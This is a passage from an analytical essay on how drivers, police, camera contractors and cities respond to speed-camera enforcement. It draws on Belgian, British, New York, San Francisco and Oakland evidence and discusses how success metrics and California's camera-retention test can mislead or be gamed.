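These models assume that drivers don't change roads. If the 50 unannounced segments run parallel to the announced ones, drivers who want to speed can switch to them. The models also assume that the police patrol the announced zone as promised. If nobody speeds there, the patrols catch nobody, and a police chief under pressure may decide they would be more useful elsewhere.

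The Finnish study shows what can happen without that commitment, using payoffs from the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik. Enforcement costs the police 10,000, unchecked speeding costs them 20,000, and if nobody speeds and nobody patrols they lose nothing. A driver gains 50 from speeding unobserved, loses 300 if caught and loses 50 by obeying the limit. In equilibrium, the police enforce with probability $p$ and drivers speed with probability $q$, where

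$$50-350p=-50 \quad\text{and}\quad 20{,}000\,q=10{,}000.$$

So the police enforce 29% of the time and drivers speed half the time. If a higher fine raises a caught driver's loss from 300 to 600, the police cut enforcement to 15% of the time, and drivers still speed half the time. An automatic camera on a fixed schedule avoids this because nobody decides each day whether enforcement is worth the effort.

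### Announced checks in Belgium

The police in the Belgian province of East Flanders planned radar checks at least a month ahead and announced many of them through newspapers, radio and the internet. Each announcement gave a stretch of highway, typically 30 to 40 km long, and a six-hour period, but not the radar's exact location, the direction it would point or how long it would operate. The police hid the radar so that drivers couldn't slow down just for it.

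Eeckhout and colleagues analysed these checks from 2000 to mid-2003, covering about 6.5 million passing vehicles. Because the police also ran unannounced checks, the researchers could compare warned drivers with unwarned ones. The schedule rotated fairly mechanically and didn't noticeably target times when people sped more.

On the two main motorways, an announcement raised the chance of driving past an active radar from about 1% or 2% to between 20% and 24%. The share of drivers going fast enough for a ticket fell by 5% to 16% on one motorway and by 8% to 19% on the other, depending on the statistical model. About 3% of drivers on the first motorway normally went that fast, so at most one driver in 200 there slowed below the ticket threshold.

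That is a small response to a risk that had become 15 to 24 times as high. Many drivers may not have heard the announcement. If only one in ten had heard it and all of them obeyed, speeding would have fallen by 10%, which is about what happened. The study has no data on who had heard it, so it can't distinguish drivers who didn't know about the higher risk from those who knew and sped anyway. Its standard errors also treat millions of cars as independent observations, although they were recorded in only about 1,200 radar sessions, so the estimates are less precise than they appear.

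The police's behaviour fits the theory better. Their annual limit on tickets rose sharply, and the number they issued went from about 34,000 in 2000 to 78,000 in 2002. The theory predicts that they would respond to a higher limit with more crackdowns of the same intensity. Announced checks rose from 66 to 337 a year, while the chance of meeting the radar during one hardly changed. But the police would have done the same if they had simply kept to their habit of putting the radar out for about three hours at a time.

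Eeckhout and colleagues estimate that 10,000 extra tickets would deter about 4,000 speeders. The tickets would cost about $5,000 to process, and the slower drivers would lose time worth about $670. On their assumptions about speed and deaths, the cost is $6.8 million per life saved, which is within economists' usual range of values for a life. They conclude that the amount of enforcement was about right. They count only deaths, so including serious injuries would strengthen the case for more enforcement.

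The Belgian police didn't keep the fines and had a limit on how many tickets they could write, so nobody could accuse them of hiding radars for the money. This arrangement is probably easier to copy than the theory.

Some evidence on unpredictable checks also comes from drunk-driving enforcement. Chicago Policy Review's *Drunk Drivers* describes an experiment in India in which economists worked with police whose checks had been infrequent and at fixed locations. The experiment found that police could use game theory to deter drunk drivers and reduce crashes.

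### Speed limiters for repeat offenders

All of these designs let the driver decide whether speeding is worth the risk. A speed limiter removes that choice by stopping the car from going faster than the limit, or than a set margin above it. It works where there are no cameras, and it works on drivers who don't care about a $50 fine.

Under a state law, New York City plans to put speed limiters in repeat speeders' cars from 2027, if the city council passes the necessary bill. The limiters would prevent only a small part of the city's speeding. Vehicles with 16 or more camera tickets accounted for at least 235,000 tickets in 2025, equal to about 4% of the notices issued in 2023. The safety benefit could be considerably larger than 4%, given how often the worst offenders' vehicles are in serious crashes.

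Drivers could also game a limiter by disconnecting it, borrowing another car or transferring the car to a relative. Or they could avoid qualifying for one. If the threshold were 16 tickets a year, a household with two cars could collect 15 on each. Tampering, like ghost plates, will appeal most to the people who speed most.

Cameras could help catch drivers who tamper with their speed limiters. New York's cameras allow a 10 mph margin, so a car whose limiter keeps it within that margin should never get another speeding ticket. A single new ticket would be a good reason to inspect the limiter. This check fails if the driver also hides the plate or uses a different car, and then the police have to find the driver on the road.

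## Choosing targets and judging success when drivers adapt

After choosing its cameras, an agency has to decide how to measure success. Ticket counts, revenue and speed at the camera are the easiest measures because the system records them automatically, but all three can improve while the danger stays the same, moves down the road or goes unrecorded.

| Figure | What can improve it besides safer driving |
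|---|---|
| More tickets | A more sensitive camera, or a site with more speeding |
| Fewer tickets | Hidden plates, broken cameras or a backlog of unprocessed offences |
| More revenue | Anything that produces more tickets, or a higher fine |
| Lower speed at the camera | Drivers who brake for it and then speed up again |

Officials can present either a rise or a fall in tickets as good news. *Speed Safety Camera Program* (Leng and Hornbostel, 2026), a presentation from San Francisco's Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), reports that the city's monthly warnings and citations rose by 38% between January and March 2026, from 38,297 to 52,941. Yet pneumatic tubes laid across the road counted fewer speeding vehicles in February than in the previous autumn. Leng and Hornbostel attribute the rise to big events and better cameras, and advise against using citation levels to judge how people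 drive.

OakDOT's *Oakland Speed Safety Cameras* (2026) reports that tickets dropped between mid-May and mid-June 2026 because the camera contractor, Verra, was short of staff and couldn't process them in time. It also reports that warnings jumped in February after a fix to software that had been screening out valid ones.

Revenue is a particularly odd target, since a camera that stops all speeding earns nothing. San Francisco expects its five-year pilot to cost $7.4 million, according to SFMTA's *One Year in, Speeding is Down by 79%* (2026). The 163,906 citations the city issued between August 2025 and March 2026 had a face value of at least $8.2 million, though unpaid fines and discounts for poorer drivers will reduce the amount collected. If speeding keeps falling, the income will fall too, and a department that relied on it would run short of money.

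### New York's 94% and 14%

NYC DOT (2025) announced a 94% reduction in speeding at New York's camera locations. The figure is the fall in daily violations per camera, so it leaves out drivers within the 10 mph margin, cars with unreadable plates and all speeding elsewhere.

The average also mixes old cameras with new ones. The programme started in 20 school zones and now has more than 2,400 cameras. If the first camera catches 100 speeders a day, and the city then adds nine cameras on quieter streets that catch 20 each, the average falls from 100 to 28, a drop of 72%, although nobody has slowed down. It's unclear how much this contributed to the 94% drop. Tube surveys in California have found falls of 70% or more at camera sites, so much of New York's drop is probably real.

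The 14% figure is closer to the target outcome, but it is the percentage-point gap between a 3% fall in injuries and deaths on streets that got cameras in 2022 and an 11% rise on comparison streets. Relative to the comparison streets' trend, the camera streets had about 13% fewer injuries and deaths (97/111 ≈ 0.87). In NYC DOT's press release, State Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal mistakenly describes the figure as a 14% decrease at the camera locations, where the actual decrease was 3%.

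This figure covers only one year's installations and gives a minor injury the same weight as a death. The city also chooses sites partly for their crash history, so injuries there might have fallen relative to other streets even without cameras.

A large fall in offences often comes with a much smaller fall in injuries. At fixed cameras in towns in Britain's national camera programme, the share of vehicles going at least 15 mph over the limit fell by 94%, and average speed fell by about 16%. Allsop (2010), in *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*, judged that the cameras had reduced deaths and serious injuries at these sites by 35% to 40%.

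The share of ticketed drivers who don't get a second ticket, which cities also report, can be high even if nobody changes their driving. In San Francisco, about 63% of owners who receive a notice don't receive another. The SFMTA, in a report quoted in *More Evidence San Francisco's Enforcement Cameras Reduce Speeding* (Rudick, 2026), takes this as a sign that one notice is enough for most drivers. But if notices fell on drivers at random, at an average of 0.8 each, and nobody changed their driving, 65% of recipients would still get only one. The San Francisco figure was 65% six months earlier, and one would expect it to fall as drivers have more time to be caught again. In Oakland, 58% of citations go to owners with addresses outside the city, some of whom may avoid a second ticket because they rarely pass a camera.

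### Why cameras look good after a bad year

Authorities often choose camera sites after a bad run of crashes, and crashes at such sites tend to fall even without a camera (regression to the mean).

Imagine 1,000 equally dangerous stretches of road, each averaging four injury crashes every three years. In any three-year period, about 51 of them will have eight or more crashes by chance alone, with an average of 8.7. Suppose the authority installs empty yellow camera boxes on those 51 stretches, and the boxes have no effect. The stretches will average four crashes again over the next three years, so a simple before-and-after comparison will show a 54% reduction that the boxes did not cause.

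Real roads differ in how dangerous they are, so the illusion is usually smaller than this, but it can still be large. Some of the local partnerships that ran Britain's cameras gave Allsop records from before the three-year periods they had used to choose sites. Deaths and serious injuries rose from 757 in the earlier years to 910 in the years used for selection. If they had followed the national trend, they would have fallen to about 681, so roughly a quarter of the 910 was probably bad luck.

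Regression to the mean is harder to correct for than to spot. In a study of 164 mobile camera sites in British towns, fatal and serious collisions fell by 51.6% after allowing only for the national trend, and by 17.6% after allowing for regression to the mean as well. The researchers estimated each site's normal number of crashes from ordinary roads with similar traffic. Allsop objects that the camera sites' normal level was probably higher, because engineers had picked them for their history of speed-related crashes. He estimates that mobile cameras in towns reduce deaths and serious injuries by 15% to 30%.

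### How operators respond to incentives

The people who run cameras adapt to what others measure, as drivers do. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. If the tasks compete for a worker's attention, paying for results on a measured task draws effort away from the others. For instance, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores has less reason to encourage curiosity.

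Let $B_1$ be the value of an extra hour on the measured task, $B_2$ the value of an hour on the unmeasured one, and $s$ the hours that the unmeasured task loses for each hour that the measured one gains. In a simple version of their model, a bonus for the measured task is worth paying only if

$$B_1 > sB_2.$$

An official might divide the week between issuing tickets and redesigning dangerous junctions. If a bonus for tickets adds four hours of ticketing and takes away two hours of redesign, $s$ is 0.5. If an hour of redesign also prevents twice as much harm as an hour of ticketing, the bonus doesn't reduce total harm, and the city would do better to pay a flat salary. The case for a bonus is even weaker when the measure is noisy, because workers dislike having their pay depend on luck.

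A small decision by the operator can greatly change the number of tickets. In 2014, Chicago's inspector general reported that the city had begun accepting red-light tickets when the yellow had lasted as little as 2.9 seconds, having previously required 3.0. The city hadn't shortened its yellow lights, but the new threshold produced about 77,000 extra tickets at $100 each, or $7.7 million. There may have been a technical reason for the change, since small electrical variations can make a three-second yellow come out slightly short. An official who judged the programme by its tickets would have seen a big improvement, but it's hard to believe that the extra tickets made anyone much safer, since a car at 30 mph travels only 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second.

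A contractor that earns money from each ticket has a similar temptation. If, hypothetically, it gets $20 per ticket and a doubtful image has a 40% chance of passing the city's review, submitting that image earns $8 on average. The contractor also loses money if the city lengthens a yellow light or moves a camera to a street with more crashes but less speeding.

Paying for each working camera removes these temptations, because the contractor earns the same however many drivers it catches. New York's contractor gets no share of the fines. California's speed-camera law, *Assembly Bill No. 645* (2023), bans paying camera suppliers by the notice or by a share of revenue. A city may pay a separate, unaffiliated company per notice, but only for processing notices that a city employee has already issued, so the company can't create its own work.

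A flat fee has a weakness too, because the contractor gains nothing by processing more offences. Verra attributed Oakland's backlog to more violations than it had expected and to trainees dropping out. A city could deduct money for late notices, broken cameras and errors found in random checks. But it would have to pay for the checks, and the contractor might neglect whatever they didn't cover.

The city's own incentives also matter. New York pays its camera fines into the general fund, so the city profits from them, but its transport department doesn't directly. California goes further by requiring cities to spend any surplus on other ways of slowing traffic, such as speed humps, or lose it to a state fund after three years. Cities must also maintain their previous spending on such measures, so they can't use the fines to replace it.

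### California's test for keeping a camera

Assembly Bill 645 allows six cities to try speed cameras, and a later law added Malibu. A camera can't stay at a site for more than 18 months unless the city has met at least one of three conditions there:

- The 85th percentile speed has fallen.
- The number of vehicles exceeding the limit by 10 mph or more has fallen by 20%.
- The number of violators with two or more violations at the site has fallen by 20%.

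Under the 2023 law, the limit doesn't apply if the city adds traffic calming to the street, which can mean anything from a roundabout to a bicycle lane. If the calming doesn't reduce violations enough within a year of completion, the city has to add more or remove the camera. In August 2026, the legislature sent the governor another bill amending the same section, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1279* (2026).

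San Francisco, which has the longest record, switched on its first cameras in March 2025 and began issuing fines that August. The share of drivers going at least 10 mph over the limit had fallen by 72% after six months, almost 80% after a year and 84% after 18 months, according to *18 months in, San Francisco's speed camera pilot proves effective* (Lindsey, 2026), an article from the campaign group Walk San Francisco. *SFMTA report shows automated speed enforcement cameras are reducing speeds* (Chinn, 2026) quotes SFMTA's director of transportation, Julie Kirschbaum, calling the pilot an "amazing success".

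These figures come from tube surveys, so hidden plates and processing delays don't affect them. The one-year comparison covered only 27 of the 33 sites, because construction and light rail prevented tube counts at the other six. At those 27 sites, the number of vehicles going at least 10 mph over the limit fell from 45,583 to 5,795.

SFMTA also points out that the share of citations for driving at least 16 mph over the limit has fallen, from about half in August 2025 to less than 30% by March 2026. This is much weaker evidence, because by law a vehicle's first offence at 11 to 15 mph over the limit brings only a warning. In the first month, most drivers in that band had not yet received their warning. Once they had, their further offences became citations, so the share for higher speeds would have fallen even if nobody had slowed down. Better cameras that caught more of the slower speeders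 could have had the same effect.

Oakland began issuing warnings in January 2026. Between the summers of 2024 and 2026, the number of vehicles going at least 11 mph over the limit fell by 70% on average across its 18 sites, and the 85th percentile speed fell by 3 mph on average. The city took its first measurements before it announced the sites and repeated them in 2025, after the announcement but before installation. OakDOT reports that average speeds fell by about 23% in the first year. Average speeds can't have fallen that much if the 85th percentile speed fell by only 3 mph in two years, so the 23% is presumably the fall in speeding vehicles. If so, the number of speeding vehicles fell by about 61% from its 2025 level after installation.

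The other cities have few results so far. None of those in Los Angeles County had a system running by October 2025, according to Streetsblog California's *Speed Camera Programs Working in San Francisco, Floundering in Bureaucracy in L.A* (2025). San Jose and Los Angeles were still developing theirs in May 2026.

### Whether a city could game the test

San Francisco and Oakland both recorded far larger falls in speeding than the law requires, and there is no sign that either city gamed the test. But a city with useless cameras could pass it quite easily.

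The condition on 85th percentile speed sets no minimum reduction, so a fall of a tenth of a mile per hour is enough. Even if cameras had no effect, ordinary variation in traffic would produce a fall at about half of sites. The test also doesn't specify when to measure, so a city could improve its chances by measuring in a rainy week. The condition on repeat violators depends on tickets, so a backlog like Oakland's could help a site meet it.

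The law requires a warning sign no more than 500 feet before each camera and a public list of camera locations. A driver who slows between the sign and the camera, then speeds up again, improves all three measures and can also help the city pass the test.

Still, the legislature had a good reason to start with speeds, because tubes can detect a large change in speed within days, while a fall in crashes can take years to detect. Suppose a city has 33 camera sites and 33 similar sites without cameras, each with about four injury crashes a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in crashes, the city would need about 350 crashes at the comparison sites, which would take nearly three years. The law also requires a report in the fifth year that compares collisions at camera sites with citywide figures and separates them by severity.

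The test also compares current speeds with speeds before the camera was installed. A camera that has nearly eliminated speeding therefore still passes, even though it might fail if the city ranked sites by tickets.

### A procedure for designers

Designers can avoid many of these problems by working through seven steps, most of them before the first camera goes up.

Officials planning a camera program should start by listing everything that drivers, contractors and other officials might do in response, legal or not. When Queensland added demerit points for driving 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, it gave drivers a reason to slow down and also a reason to nominate someone else as the driver. An official who had listed both responses could have arranged random checks on nominations before the change. Interviews are a cheap way to build the list. Truelove and colleagues learned a lot from 26 police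 officers in one study and 58 drivers in another. The work might take a few weeks of staff time, and drivers will still think of responses that aren't on the list.

The designer should next work out which response costs drivers least. In the two-speed example, slowing at the camera cost the fast driver 2 cents and slowing everywhere cost 51 cents, so the designer should expect many drivers to slow only at the camera. This calculation takes minutes, but estimating the cost of hiding a plate or making a false nomination requires research, and the estimate will change as sellers enter the market.

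Designers also need to consider how much harm a response does, because one that is easy for drivers isn't necessarily worth preventing. Slowing early for a speed camera does very little harm, while braking hard at a red-light camera can cause a rear-end crash. Lengthening the yellow light before installing the camera reduces that harm and takes little time. If a junction's lights change twice in a 90-second cycle, an extra second of yellow each time uses about 2% of the cycle.

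Speed measurements should extend beyond the camera, since crash reductions near fixed cameras fade within a kilometre or so. A city could lay speed-measuring tubes at the camera, a few hundred metres before and after it, and on the nearest parallel street. Lindsey reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found drivers in San Francisco slowing down beyond the camera sites too, but doesn't say by how much or how far. In an early British study that Allsop describes, drivers who slowed on roads with cameras said they had also slowed on similar roads without them, but people don't always drive the way they say they do. Measuring at four places costs roughly four times as much as measuring at one, and some streets aren't suitable for tubes.

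The agency also needs to count the vehicles that its system couldn't read. This is harder in California, where cities have five business days to destroy any photograph that doesn't lead to a notice. The rule protects drivers' privacy, but it also destroys evidence of hidden plates and contractor errors. Before deleting the images, a city could log the speed, the time and the reason for each rejection, and have an employee check a random sample. The log would reveal very little about anyone because it would contain no plates or photographs, and the main burden would be the employee's time.

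Comparison sites are politically harder. Speeding in Oakland fell before the cameras arrived, but the evaluation had no comparison sites, so the city can't tell whether this was because drivers had heard about the cameras or because traffic was slowing across the city. Oakland could solve this by choosing camera locations by lottery and using the streets that weren't drawn as comparison sites. The law limits the city to 18 locations, so if it had 36 equally suitable streets, half would go without a camera anyway. A lottery would protect as many people as any other method, and the city could hold separate draws for different neighbourhoods to meet the law's requirement for diverse locations. But officials would have to tell some residents that their dangerous street had lost a draw.

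The last step is to decide in advance when to remove a camera. California's law covers cameras that don't work, but a city also needs to know whether it can safely remove one that does. Wen Hu, a researcher at IIHS, told the Miami Herald (2026) that there was no research on how long a speed camera must stay in place to keep speeds down. Hu's own research found that fatal crashes at junctions with traffic lights rose after large American cities turned off their red-light cameras.

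A city could find out by switching off a few randomly chosen cameras for three months, telling drivers, and leaving the tubes in place. It would turn a camera back on if speeding there rose by more than an amount set beforehand. The trial would put people at risk of death or injury, and Allsop's figures can be used to estimate that risk. He calculated that switching off all of Britain's cameras, at more than 4,000 sites, could lead to about 800 more deaths and serious injuries a year, or one for every five sites. At that rate, switching off ten cameras for three months would cause about half a death or serious injury on average.
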